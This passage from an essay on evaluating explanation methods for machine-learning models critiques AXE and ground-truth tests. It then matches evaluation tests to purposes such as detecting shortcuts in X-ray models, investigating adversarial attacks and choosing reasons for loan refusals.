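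In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They say that a fixed ground truth rewards the same explanation for all of these models and so hides the differences that matter when choosing between them.

### A reply to AXE

The objection to fixed answers is sound for human annotations, but it doesn't apply to the better tests with known answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to rely on a particular watermark, and their ground truth holds only for networks like it. An attack is specific to one model and one input. Both kinds of ground truth therefore satisfy model relativism. Scores that compare the sizes of the attributions could also replace the coarse ones in the example with two coefficients.

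The validation of AXE also relies on ground truth by construction. Rawal and colleagues can count ten successes out of ten only because they know the models were built to decide by race or gender. AXE doesn't need this ground truth for everyday use, but without it there would be no evidence that AXE works.

A more serious problem is that a feature can predict the output without the model using it. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the model uses only $x_1$. The neighbours are the same for either feature, so an explanation that picks $x_2$ gets a perfect score from AXE. With the images of birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, AXE could not tell whether a network uses the animal or the background.

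The same problem limits AXE when models predict alike. AXE uses only the data, the model's outputs on those data and the explanation, so if two models give the same output for every input in the dataset, any given explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model uses $x_1$ and the other $x_2$. AXE therefore falls short of model relativism when the models differ only in how they produce those outputs. A planted test can separate the two models by breaking the link between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

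Some people may not mind this. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right way to credit correlated features depends on the application. An attribution that takes correlations into account gives some credit to a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model uses (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). It therefore describes the data as well as the model, and AXE is lenient towards it.

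AXE also lets the chosen features differ from one input to the next, so an explainer can score well using only irrelevant features. Suppose the two outputs are equally common and ten features are unrelated to them. For any one input, the neighbours on an irrelevant feature have about an even chance of predicting the right output. An explainer that has access to the output can try all ten features and pick one that works. If the chances are independent, it will find one for 99.9% of inputs and get an almost perfect score with $n = 1$. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes a related failure, in which a model trained to select important features encodes the answer in its choice of features.

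*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) uses more of the explanation by turning it into one curve per feature, adding up the curves, and measuring how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on new data. The paper compares SHAP with partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to each of its possible values. SHAP did slightly worse when the features were independent, but better on real data with dependent features. Rankings from a prediction test therefore depend on the data, as do rankings from tests with known answers.

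They also damaged explanations to test which quality scores would get worse. Two established measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. This check needs no ground truth about the model, only the assumption that scrambling an explanation makes it worse.

### Which test suits which purpose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any one of three common faithfulness scores can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two. They conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. Evaluators must also decide which inputs to compare, and the example with 1,000 pixels shows how much this can matter.

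| Purpose | Suitable test |
| --- | --- |
| Checking whether an explainer would reveal a suspected shortcut | Plant a similar feature and assign the labels at random |
| Finding out how an attack fooled a network in use | Attack known regions of that network's inputs |
| Checking whether an explainer finds the whole cause | Use a trigger, after testing which of its parts the network needs |
| Checking an explainer's code | Use hand-built networks |
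| Helping people predict a model's outputs | Use AXE or rebuild the predictions from the explanation |

A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays should plant tags of a realistic size and position, including faint ones. It also needs to train a control network on the original labels, with the tags placed on randomly chosen images.

A security team that investigates attacks needs a different test set-up. It can attack its own network by changing only known regions of the input images, and choose target classes for which the original image contains little evidence. If it has the clean copy of an image, it should use that as the reference input, because the explanation needs to show what the attack changed. If it expects attackers to know which explainer it uses, it should also test with patches optimised so that the explainer's maps don't highlight them.

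The choice is harder for a lender. US law requires creditors to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, and Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's design choices and leaves others open. A planted feature could show whether the explainer identifies a factor that the model is known to need, but it can't settle whether the reasons should compare the applicant with an average customer or with someone who narrowly got the loan. These two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.
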